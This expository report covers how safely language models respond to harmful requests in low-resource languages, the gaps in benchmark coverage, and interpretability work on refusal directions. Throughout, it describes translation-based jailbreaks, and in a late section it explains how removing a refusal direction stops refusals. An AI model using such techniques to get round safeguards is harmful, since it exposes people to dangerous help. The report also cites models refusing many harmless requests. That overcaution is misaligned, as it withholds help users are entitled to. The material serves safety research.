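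Real messages also usually reach a model with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the user does not see. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in seven languages, the failure rate on single harmful requests was 5.33% without a system prompt and 0.47% with the one prepared for Anthropic's chat website. Neither figure is the rate that users face, because Anthropic grades these answers strictly and switches off its other safeguards for the test. Companies that build products on the model write their own system prompts, so their failure rates could also differ.

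Different researchers often test different formats, using different models and grading methods. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) describes safety evaluation as fragmented for this reason, with tests often limited to a single format or type of threat. The report uses one protocol for text, image and multilingual tests of leading models, which makes the results easier to compare.

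Even a developer that tests every language and every format can miss combinations of the two. If it tests harmful text in seven languages but harmful images only in English, it has no result for a photo with a Hindi caption. The number of prompts needed to cover every combination grows quickly. Forty-two languages in four formats (text, images, speech and long documents) make 168 combinations, which would require more than 87,000 prompts at 520 each, the number in Kaur's calculation.

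### Public benchmarks and safety research

Public benchmarks typically include more languages than Anthropic's seven, but still very few of those that people speak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 languages in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for advanced cyberattacks are especially concentrated in English. The Forum also writes that safety training is rarely done in languages other than English, and then only in a handful of high-resource ones. This claim carries some weight because the Forum's members train such models themselves, although the brief gives no figures from them.

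AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 types of harm in English, French and Chinese and includes prompts that combine text with images. MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Tamil, a low-resource language with many speakers, would be an important addition. Neither the current nor the planned list includes Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Government institutes have covered somewhat more languages. In a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, they translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages.

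The table puts these tests beside the evidence about traffic.

| Data | Kind | Languages | Formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, June 2026 | traffic, by user | over half mainly non-English, led by Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic | no breakdown |
| WildChat, 2023–24 | traffic, by turn | 53% English, 13% Chinese, 12% Russian | text |
| ShareChat, 2023–25 | traffic, by conversation | mostly English, then Japanese | mainly text |
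| Claude Fable 5.1, single harmful requests | test | Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese, Russian | single messages |
| GPT-6 Astra, image requests | test | no breakdown | text with images |
| AILuminate | test | English, French, Chinese | text, and text with images |

Arabic is the only one of ChatGPT's three leading non-English languages named in any of the tests in the table. None of the three fastest-growing languages is named, and none of the tests includes speech.

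Safety tests can be good for finding weaknesses even if their mix of languages looks nothing like user traffic. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to choose languages by risk, considering the number of speakers, the variety of scripts and language families, and where attackers are active. It suggests full tests for high-priority languages, basic tests for others, and at least a minimum check for low-resource languages. It recommends running jailbreak tests in more languages, since an attacker can pick any language, including one that hardly any ordinary users write in. To estimate total harm, the developer would still have to weight each language's results by its share of traffic.

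Academic research also gives little attention to languages other than English. Yong and colleagues surveyed safety papers and found that these languages mostly appear in large comparisons and rarely get a study of their own. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in only one paper, which covered about 30 languages. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never state that they studied English, while all the papers on other languages name them. Readers can easily mistake such an English result for a fact about the model in general.

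The survey covers only papers that have "safe" or "safety" in the abstract and appeared at conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. It misses work that uses other words, such as papers on toxic language. But Yong and colleagues chose these venues because they expected more linguistic variety there than at the big machine learning conferences. If they are right, English may be even more dominant elsewhere.

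They also observe that multilingual adversarial testing mostly uses languages that developers included in the later stages of training. Models are probably safer in those languages than in others. If so, the test results overstate how safe models are in untested languages.

AI developers have acknowledged part of the problem. According to the Frontier Model Forum's summary, the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise the need for better multilingual capabilities and for tests in under-represented languages and cultural contexts. Recognising a need is a weak commitment, and the Forum still described multilingual testing as limited in July 2026.

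### What translated prompts miss

Most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones. Translation helps researchers compare languages because the model receives the same request in each one. If the model refuses in English and complies in Bengali, the topic of the request cannot explain the difference. If native speakers wrote each set of prompts from scratch, the Bengali set might contain harder requests than the English one.

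Translating a test prompt can change its meaning without anyone noticing. If a translation program translates "snow", English slang for cocaine, literally, a question about buying drugs becomes one about the weather. The model answers it, the grader finds nothing harmful, and the test records a safe answer to a drug question the model never received. The Frontier Model Forum calls such shifts in meaning semantic drift. It also warns of "translationese", the unnatural wording typical of translated text. A model may respond differently to this wording than to the way people really write.

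Even a perfect translation of an English test covers only the harms its author thought of. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for people of Asian descent who have supposedly adopted Western values ("yellow" outside, "white" inside). Someone writing a hate speech test in the United States would probably not include it. A grader who relies on a literal translation might also mark a compliment as abuse. Yong and colleagues mention a Chinese word that literally means "dick" but can express admiration for someone's talent.

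Native speakers can quickly find many stereotypes that a test written in English could miss. Singapore's media authority invited more than 350 people from nine Asian countries to look for stereotypes in language models' answers, and they found over 1,000 in regional languages. Because they were deliberately looking for problems, the count doesn't measure how often ordinary users would see one.

Local conditions also affect how dangerous an answer is. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an answer about biological materials may pose little risk in a country that controls access to them but give an attacker real help in a country that does not. Common crimes differ by country too, so a fraud test translated into Swahili might ask how to forge an American cheque, when a fraudster in Kenya would be more interested in mobile payments. A model that always refuses the cheque request could still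 explain how to empty someone's mobile account.

An attacker who puts an English request through a translation service sends the same kind of stiffly worded text that a machine-translated benchmark contains. A Swahili speaker asking her own question writes differently, perhaps with abbreviations, English words and local place names. A benchmark of translated prompts may therefore predict attackers' success fairly well but poorly predict the harm that ordinary speakers encounter.

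Translated benchmarks have another weakness if the English original is old and public. A model may have seen the English prompts during training and learned to refuse them, and some of that learning may carry over to the translations. The model would then do better on the benchmark than on new requests in the same language. According to the Frontier Model Forum, leaks of test prompts into training data are harder to detect in multilingual tests than in English ones.

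People who can write new prompts are hard to find. For a test on biological weapons in Hausa, a developer needs a native Hausa speaker who knows enough biology to judge whether an answer would help an attacker. The prompts can also contain dangerous details. Every extra translator or outside translation service adds a way for them to leak, and export-control laws may restrict who can read them. The Forum therefore recommends keeping high-risk tests private and renewing them regularly. It also advises publishing summary results for each language, dialect or script, which would let outsiders see where a model is weak without seeing the prompts.

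## Are models less safe in low-resource languages?

Many models are less safe in low-resource languages than in English, but the gap varies greatly between models, and some fail more often in English. Two studies from 2023 led researchers to expect a large gap everywhere. The larger studies from 2026 have conflicting results, partly because they tested different models and counted failures in different ways.

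### The findings from 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated harmful English requests with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4 in 12 languages. The model gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English and 79% in low-resource languages. A request counted towards the 79% if it worked in any of several languages, so the figure measures how often an attacker who tries them all would succeed, not how often an ordinary speaker of one language would get a harmful answer.

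The other finding is a threefold difference between low- and high-resource languages, which Deng and colleagues measured without trying to trick the models. They published their prompts as MultiJail, which several later studies reuse. Results also varied by topic, which the overall ratio doesn't show. ChatGPT did notably worse in Bengali than in other languages on questions about weapons, but on substance abuse the outlier was Thai, a medium-resource language.

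Researchers still rely on both results. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026), a systematic review, calls the evidence of greater vulnerability consistent and repeats the 79% figure, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston wrote in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (October 2026) that safety behaviour "collapses in low-resource languages", citing the same two studies.

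### Failures that appear after translation

The broadest recent study seems to support the older view. Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. He took the prompts each model had answered safely in English and measured the share that drew an unsafe answer after translation. This "bypass rate" averaged between 21.9% and 44.4%, depending on the model.

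Migone is a vice president at Welo Data, a company that sells multilingual training data and so has a commercial interest in the gap. Welo Data's *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025) describes what appears to be the same study, so the models probably date from 2025 or earlier. The company used commercial software to translate prompts from existing English collections, including MultiJail, and had an automatic grader judge about 210,000 answers, or roughly 270 per model and language. Some of the prompts were controversial or harmless, so the results are not quite failure rates as defined earlier.

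A high bypass rate does not show that a model is less safe after translation. Suppose a model answers the same 1,000 harmful requests in English and in Swahili, with these invented results:

| | Safe in Swahili | Harmful in Swahili | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in English | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Harmful in English | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

This model is safer in Swahili, where it fails on 20% of the requests, than in English, where it fails on 30%. Its bypass rate is still 20%, because it fails in Swahili on 140 of the 700 requests that it handled safely in English. That rate leaves out the 240 requests that the model handled safely only in Swahili. Because the calculation includes only requests with no English failures, translation can only make the model look less safe. Part of any bypass rate is also due to chance. Models often answer differently when they receive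 the same request twice, so some of the 140 requests would have drawn a harmful answer on a second try in English.

The bypass rate measures how many refused requests attackers could get answered by switching languages. The plain failure rate matters more for estimates of total harm, and Welo Data reports how much it rose in four groups of models. It rose by 20 to 25 percentage points in the most vulnerable group, by about 15 in the next and by 6 to 9 in the third. In the last group it rose by less than 6 points because the models gave many unsafe answers in every language, including English. A model in this group can have a high bypass rate even though translation barely changes how safe it is.

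Counting only the prompts that a model answered safely in English can also distort comparisons between models, because each model may be scored on a different set. Suppose there are 100 easy prompts and 100 borderline ones. Model A answers all 200 safely in English, then fails on 5 easy and 35 borderline prompts after translation. Its bypass rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%. Model B answers the easy prompts safely in English but fails on every borderline one, so only the easy prompts remain in its set. After translation it fails on 10 of those, for a bypass rate of 10%. B appears twice as safe only because the borderline prompts it failed in English were excluded. If the tester compares the models on the easy prompts alone, which both answered safely in English, A's rate is 5% and B's is 10%, so the ranking reverses.

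Migone calculated bypass rates from the same answers using three conditioning schemes that are supposed to estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank depending on the scheme. The study is therefore weak evidence about which of the ten models is safest.

Welo Data offers somewhat better evidence about languages. It reports that the odds of an unsafe answer were 60 to 90% higher in Niger-Congo languages (such as Swahili and Yoruba) and Nilo-Saharan languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If a model gave unsafe answers to 30% of prompts in the Indo-European group, that would mean 41 to 45% in the other two. Word order made no meaningful difference. But Migone warns that the languages with the most unsafe answers also tended to be those where the translations broke down, so some of the differences between language families may come from the translation software.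 Models also differed in which languages produced the most unsafe answers, and those differences remained after all his statistical controls.

### Models that fail most often in English

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, reached a very different result with MultiJail. They sent its 315 prompts in ten languages to models from five families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok). They ran most models at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations, and collected ten answers per prompt from each. GPT-5.2 graded the resulting 1.9 million answers.

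Across all languages, failure rates ranged from 2.3% for one Claude configuration to 28.1% for one Grok configuration. GPT models often failed most in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the earlier studies. But 22 of the 61 configurations failed most often in English: all 16 from Grok, all 4 from DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 from Claude. The Grok configurations had an average failure rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

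The count of 22 makes the reversal look more widespread than it is. The 61 configurations come from only 16 models, and results from the same model at four settings are not four independent pieces of evidence. The DeepSeek configurations all failed about 3% of the time overall, so the differences between languages were probably small. But the reversal for Grok is too large to dismiss. Zhang and colleagues read 300 pairs of answers from configurations that did worst in English and found that the grades were right. The model complied in detail in English and briefly refused in the low-resource language.

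Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a second benchmark, XSafety, whose creators had translated the prompts with Google Translate. Again 22 configurations did worst in English, this time out of 53, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok configurations had left it. So the reversal occurs with both benchmarks, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts. The XSafety results are noisier because Zhang and colleagues took only one answer per prompt.

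### Separating the model, the prompt and the language

A failure rate doesn't show why a model failed. The model may be weak in general, the request may be hard to recognise as harmful, or something may have gone wrong in one particular language. Zhang and colleagues separated these possibilities with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate a student's ability and the difficulty of each question at the same time, so that a student with a hard exam does not look worse than one with an easy exam. Here the models are the students, the prompts are the questions, and a safe answer counts as correct. The probability of a safe answer is

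P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Zero becomes 50%, 3 becomes about 95% and −3 about 5%. The other symbols have these meanings:

| Symbol | Meaning | Differs between |
|---|---|---|
| θ | the model's general robustness | models |
| δ | how much more or less robust the model is in this language | models and languages |
| β | how hard the prompt is to handle safely in English | prompts |
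| γ | how much harder the language makes every prompt | languages |
| τ | how much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ predict | prompts and languages |
| α | how sharply the prompt separates robust models from weak ones | prompts |

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. For example, a hypothetical model might have θ = 1 and a prompt might have β = −2 and α = 1. In English the expression in square brackets is then 3, so the model gives a safe answer 95% of the time. If the model is slightly less robust in Swahili (δ = −0.2) and the language is slightly harder (γ = 0.3), the expression falls to 2.5 and the probability of a safe answer falls to 92%. If this prompt is also unusually difficult in Swahili (τ = 1), the probability falls to 82%. Most of the drop from 95% to 82% comes from this one combination of prompt and language, so a developer could look for the cause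 there.

Without further restrictions, the data could not separate γ from τ, because adding 0.5 to a language's γ and subtracting 0.5 from every τ in that language would give the same predictions. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked the 40 prompts that behaved most similarly across languages and held their τ close to zero. For the other prompts, they used a statistical assumption that pulls τ towards zero unless the data clearly support a larger value. The results depend somewhat on such choices. When they used other languages instead of English as the reference, the lists of the 100 prompts with the largest τ overlapped far more than expected by chance but were far from identical.

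The prompt-specific gaps were most common in Javanese and Swahili, the two languages with the least web text. In Javanese, 44% of the prompts were harder than the language's general difficulty could explain, compared with 34% in Swahili and 17 to 27% in the other seven languages. The gaps were largest for prompts about theft, property crime and weapons, and smaller for those about discrimination. A test that covers only hate speech could therefore miss the topics on which a model's safeguards weaken most in Javanese.

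Zhang and colleagues then tested how well the formula predicts answers they had held back. They measured the chance that the formula scores a randomly chosen safe answer higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The full formula reached 0.940, and without τ it reached 0.888. A prediction based only on the average failure rate in each language scored 0.531. Knowing that a request is in Swahili therefore barely helps predict whether the answer will be safe, unless one also knows the model and the prompt. One reason is that the families' language effects run in opposite directions, so they partly cancel in the average.

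Answers in low-resource languages also varied more between attempts. A test with one answer per prompt is therefore less reliable in Javanese than in English, even with the same number of prompts.

### Refusing or failing to understand

Grok failed less often in Bengali than in English, but confused answers could lower the failure rate without any safeguard working. Zhang and colleagues had a small OpenAI model sort Grok's safe answers into genuine ones and ones that showed incomprehension. Only 2.2% showed incomprehension, and correcting for them changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. Grok's failure rate in English was still 6 to 9 points higher than in every low-resource language tested.

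This check is convincing for Grok in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, which each have tens of millions of speakers. It may not hold for smaller languages or weaker models, and a small model may itself fail to detect confusion in Javanese. Zhang and colleagues ran the full check only on Grok because no other family showed signs of the problem.

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), people labelled answers from six models to 400 prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, rating comprehension separately from harmfulness. Most of the models refused less often and gave more harmful answers in the two African languages. Where comprehension was low, models appeared safe largely because they failed to engage with the request. In Yoruba, poor comprehension limited the models' answers more than any safety policy did.

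Earlier models had the same difficulty. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave relevant answers to about 80% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, compared with nearly all in high-resource ones. In *MSTS* (2025), a test that combines images and text, 47.8% of one model's answers outside English were safe only by accident, compared with 5.0% in English. This accidental safety disappears once the model learns the language, so a developer that improves a model's Yoruba without adding safety training in it could enable the model to help with crimes it previously answered with harmless nonsense.

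### How often translation alone works now

Translation by itself rarely produced harmful answers in a smaller study from May 2026. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) translated MultiJail prompts into the low-resource languages Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. They translated each prompt back into English, compared it with the original and kept only 47 prompts whose meaning had survived well. They sent each one as a single message to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, and read every answer themselves.

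Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Across all models, the rate of harmful answers did not differ statistically significantly between languages (p = 0.089). Language did affect how often the models produced irrelevant or nonsensical answers.

But with 47 prompts, a test can easily miss a real difference. DeepSeek's results correspond to about eight harmful answers in Zulu and about six in Swahili. English also had the lowest rate for all seven models, which would be unlikely if language made no difference, although these are not seven independent results because the models received the same prompts. The study is good evidence that the rates were low, but it does not show that they were equal.

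Marx and Dunaiski compare their results with the 83.49% rate for Swahili that Deng and colleagues reported for an older ChatGPT model, and conclude that safeguards have improved. The older figure appears to come from runs in which Deng and colleagues added a jailbreak instruction to each request, so the improvement for plain translated requests is probably much smaller.

### Prompts written by native speakers

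The studies so far used translated English prompts. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines three kinds of prompt in 45,000 entries across 12 languages, from Hungarian to Malay. Some are plain translations, some are "transcreated", or adapted to the local culture, and the rest were written from scratch by native speakers. However, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the native prompts make up only a fraction of the benchmark and have no matching versions in the other languages, so they are of little use for comparing languages.

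Local content does not always make a request harder to refuse. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced terms in translated prompts with local groups, organisations and events. On their version of HarmBench, seven of eight models had a lower average failure rate on the localised prompts than on the translated ones. They could localise only some of the prompts, so the two sets are not fully comparable. The localised prompts still revealed individual failures that did not appear with the translated ones.

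A test with native prompts can also be too small to support its conclusions. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, wrote only 14 harmful requests in each of Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers, and sent them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused about 90% of the matching English requests, but about 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala.

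With 14 prompts, 35% is about five refusals, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%. The difference between Yoruba and Igala is about three prompts. Samples this small cannot establish an order among the languages, though Faruna takes the observed order as a sign that models are less safe in languages with less training data.

The gap between English and Igala is too wide to be just luck, but language may not be the cause. The English prompts were blunt requests, while those in the West African languages pursued the same aim through a story, a historical question or a piece of folklore. A fair comparison would use the same framing in English. The grader also searched for English phrases such as "cannot assist", so it could count a long refusal in Yoruba as compliance. Faruna defines the summary score as the proportion of English refusals that are lost in the other language,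 which for Igala would be 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but he reports the difference between the two refusal rates, 0.55. He acknowledges the small sample, the crude grader and the need for native speakers to review the prompts.

tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* describes a much larger benchmark for African languages, from July 2026. Its 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attempts to make models misbehave, of which 4,216 remained after validation. About 14% of these, or roughly 600 prompts, are in Yoruba, compared with Faruna's 14. The organisers have not published results for any model, so Faruna's figures cannot yet be checked against the benchmark.

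### Why the results disagree

Differences between models explain much of the disagreement. The clearest evidence comes from studies that test several models with the same prompts and grader. Neuwinger and colleagues did this with eight openly available models. Their translated versions of HarmBench cover up to 60 languages, and their translated versions of a second collection, WildGuard, cover 44. The table gives the failure rates for six of the models.

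| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuard, English | WildGuard, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 3.2% | 14.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Olmo's results would support the view from 2023 and Llama's would contradict it, while Qwen3.5 has almost no failures in any language. These are averages over languages at all resource levels. The comparison with English is also imperfect, because the translations contain some wording and harmful terms that differ from the original English prompts. But all the models received the same prompts, so these differences cannot explain why some models did worse than in English and others did better.

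Such differences greatly affect estimates of total harm. On WildGuard, Apertus-70B failed 4.4 times as often on translated prompts as on English ones, while on HarmBench, Llama failed 0.4 times as often. If 2% of a product's traffic is in languages other than English, harmful requests are equally common in every language, and innocent requests never lead to harm, then by the share-of-harm formula that 2% would account for about 8% of harmful outputs with the first ratio and 0.8% with the second. A developer therefore cannot take a risk ratio from a study of someone else's model.

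It is harder to tell how much newer models have improved. In *Multilingual Blending* (2024), GPT-4o failed on no English requests and on at most 5.83% in any other language, while the older GPT-3.5 reached 15.84% in Irish. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* compares its rate of 9.3% outside English with the 79% from 2023 and suggests that two more years of multilingual safety training explain the difference. But the 9.3% is for a small Llama model and the 79% is for GPT-4, the prompts were different, and the 79% counted a prompt as successful if it worked in any of several languages.

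The improvement is less obvious on MultiJail, which allows a somewhat closer comparison. GPT-4 failed on about 6% of the translated prompts in 2023, while the newer GPT configurations in Zhang and colleagues' study failed on 4.2 to 6.6% across all ten languages. Even this comparison is rough, because the newer study used a different grader and some of its GPT models were small, cheap versions.

The choice of prompts can reverse the result for a single model. Gemma failed more often in English on HarmBench but more often after translation on WildGuard. Some prompts are also poor tests of safety. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 MultiJail prompts, and it rated 45 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one that asks how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. A model gets credit for safety if it refuses this question and may lose credit if it answers.

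Translation quality seems to explain little of the safety gap in the larger languages. Zhang and colleagues had native speakers rate 945 of MultiJail's Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations, and the raters found notable problems or worse in 11% of them. Across all the translations, quality explained only about 1% of the variation in the prompt-specific gaps. It mattered more for outliers, such as a prompt in which "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Badly translated prompts tended to make models look less safe, perhaps because models answered questions that had become harmless in translation and were graded as if they should have refused. Translation errors may matter much more in the 78 languages that Migone tested, since machine translation is poor in many of them.

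The choice of languages also matters, but resource level is only a rough guide to how safely a model will respond. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of unsafe prompts in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish, although Turkish has far more text on the web than Bengali. A study that used Turkish as its well-resourced language and Bengali as its low-resource one would have found that the model refused more unsafe prompts in the low-resource language.

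In the same study, a second model refused unsafe prompts about equally often in every language, so a test made up only of harmful requests would have shown no difference. But the model refused 6.4% of harmless prompts in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other 11 languages. Steady refusal rates can come from general caution rather than from recognising harm. GPT-OSS, which almost never failed in the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, refused 32% of the harmless requests in their version of HarmBench and 45% in WildGuard.

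Percentage points and ratios also give different impressions of the same data. Welo Data (2026) reports that unsafe answers about hate and discrimination rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several low-resource languages, which is an increase of more than 30 points and more than fourfold. A model that goes from 0.1% to 0.5% has a similar ratio, but its rate rises by only 0.4 points. The ratio determines a language's share of harmful outputs, and the difference in points determines how many more harmful answers its speakers receive for the same requests.

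## Why does safety training fail to carry over to some languages?

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may not have recognised the request as harmful (a recognition failure), or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway (an action failure). Both failures can produce the same answer, so researchers have looked for the cause inside the models, with conflicting results. Action failures seem common in languages a model handles fairly well, while recognition probably fails in the languages it handles worst.

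### Gaps in the training data

Gaps in the training data can cause either kind of failure. The data may include too little text in the language, or no examples of refusals in it. Refusal behavior learned from English examples may not carry over to the language, and those examples may leave out harms that matter elsewhere.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reviews several studies that treat a lack of training text as the main obstacle. A model trained on little Amharic may not interpret a request well enough to detect that it is harmful. The software that splits text into tokens can make this worse by breaking words in under-represented scripts into many small fragments. Adding text later can also weaken a model's refusals. The review describes work in which this happened after a model was trained on harmless text in a new language.

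Examples of refusals are scarce too. Krasnodębska and colleagues cite a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. Translating these datasets can be hard because a language model may refuse to translate a harmful prompt. Neuwinger and colleagues got around this by replacing the dangerous words with placeholders, having a model translate the remaining harmless text, and then filling in the placeholders.

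Refusals learned in English carry over to other languages to some extent, as the training experiment by Krasnodębska and colleagues showed. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also reports transfer to languages left out of safety training, including Bengali and Nepali. But after training on English examples alone, the larger model in the Krasnodębska experiment still gave harmful answers to 13.5% of harmful requests in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian, compared with 3.2% in Czech and 2.1% in Polish. Czech and Slovak speakers can largely understand each other, so distance from English can't explain the gap between those two languages.

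The last gap concerns local harms. The systematic review describes a case where an OpenAI model, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. An innocent question could lead to such an answer, so more refusal training might not prevent it.

### How researchers read a model's internal activity

A model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, each list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers run many harmful and harmless prompts through the model, record the list at the last token of each prompt, and average the lists within each group. The difference between the two averages is a direction that points from harmless towards harmful:

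direction = (harmful average − harmless average), scaled to length 1

harmfulness score = the prompt's activations · direction

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose each list had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for harmful prompts and (0, 1) for harmless ones. The direction would be (1, 0), and a new prompt with activations (3, 2) would score 3, closer to the average score of 4 for harmful prompts than to the average of 0 for harmless ones.

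Researchers can also change the activations while the model runs. Removing the direction makes the model stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding enough of it makes the model refuse harmless ones as well. The direction therefore helps cause refusals rather than only correlating with them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, studied refusal in 14 languages. Removing a direction in a model's activations that was computed only from English prompts stopped most refusals in the other languages too, and the directions computed in different languages were nearly parallel. They attributed the remaining gap between languages to models being worse at recognizing harmful prompts outside English, where harmful and harmless prompts formed less distinct clusters.

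However, their own measurements fit this explanation poorly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the clusters were more distinct in Yoruba than in German (0.32 against 0.22, where 1 is perfect separation). Yet the model complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

### Harm that models detect without refusing

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) attribute the failures to how models act on harmful requests rather than how they represent them. They extended Wang and colleagues' prompts to 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts in each, and used GPT-4o-mini to identify refusals. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

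| Resource level | Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 85.6% | 94.5% | 83.5% | 87.9% |
| Medium | 7 | 74.4% | 92.5% | 69.8% | 78.9% |
| Low | 6 | 28.8% | 70.3% | 32.5% | 43.9% |

The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. The average refusal rate was 43.9%, but the grader counted garbled and irrelevant answers as non-refusals, so the other 56.1% were not necessarily all harmful.

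Aziz and colleagues then computed a single direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score prompts in the other languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. This was true even in several languages where the models often failed to refuse.

But harmful prompts in low-resource languages had lower scores on average, so they were less likely to reach the range where the models refuse. Suppose a model refuses at scores above 5, and harmful requests average 8 in English and 4 in Khmer, while harmless ones average 0 in both. The harmful Khmer requests are still distinguishable from harmless ones, but most fall below the threshold. When Aziz and colleagues artificially added more of the direction, refusals in low-resource languages rose, though they had to add more than for high-resource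 languages.

### Recalibrating the threshold

If the signal is present but too weak, a developer may be able to use it without retraining the model. Aziz and colleagues built a small classifier that reads the activations and labels each prompt harmful or harmless. They trained it mostly on high-resource languages, and adjusted it and set its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. While the model answers, their program adds the harmfulness direction if the classifier labelled the prompt harmful and removes it otherwise.

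In the six low-resource languages, the method raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2% and refusals of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. In some cases, refusals of harmless requests rose much more. For Qwen in Sinhala, they rose from 11.6% to 25.6%, while refusals of harmful requests rose from 41.4% to 74.7%. Without any examples from the target language, the method still helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama worse.

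Nearly all real messages are harmless, so even an average increase of 2.8 percentage points in refusals of harmless prompts would affect many messages. If a million messages included 1,000 harmful requests, as in the earlier Swahili example, and the model responded to them as it did to the test prompts, the repair would add 233 refusals of harmful requests and about 28,000 refusals of harmless ones. The harmless test prompts were ordinary instructions, so the increase could be larger for sensitive questions, such as one about the safe dose of a painkiller.

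Many harmful requests still got through. In Gemma, the classifier had missed 94% of the requests that got through. In Qwen, it had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model did not refuse even with the direction added. This failure was most common in Amharic, where it affected 52% of all harmful requests. Some of those answers may have been garbled rather than harmful.

Aziz and colleagues also tried the repair on requests about local sensitivities in Indonesia, such as religious tensions and regional separatism. The classifier missed only about 3% of them, but Qwen failed to refuse 39% and Llama 50% after the classifier had flagged the request and the program had added the direction. So a model may detect a local harm even if its safety training included few examples of it.

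### A test with harder harmless examples

These results depend on which harmless prompts the researchers compare against. A classifier can tell a request for a computer virus from a request for dinner recipes by topic or phrasing, without detecting harm. Harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer, are harder to tell from harmful ones.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, compared the two situations. They trained a classifier on the activations for English prompts and applied it unchanged to nine other languages. The easy version of the test paired harmful requests with ordinary instructions, as Aziz and colleagues had done. The hard version used XSTest, a collection of harmful requests and similar-sounding harmless ones. The table gives the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless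 one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Aya Expanse is a multilingual model.

| Language | Qwen2.5-7B, easy | Qwen2.5-7B, hard | Aya Expanse, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

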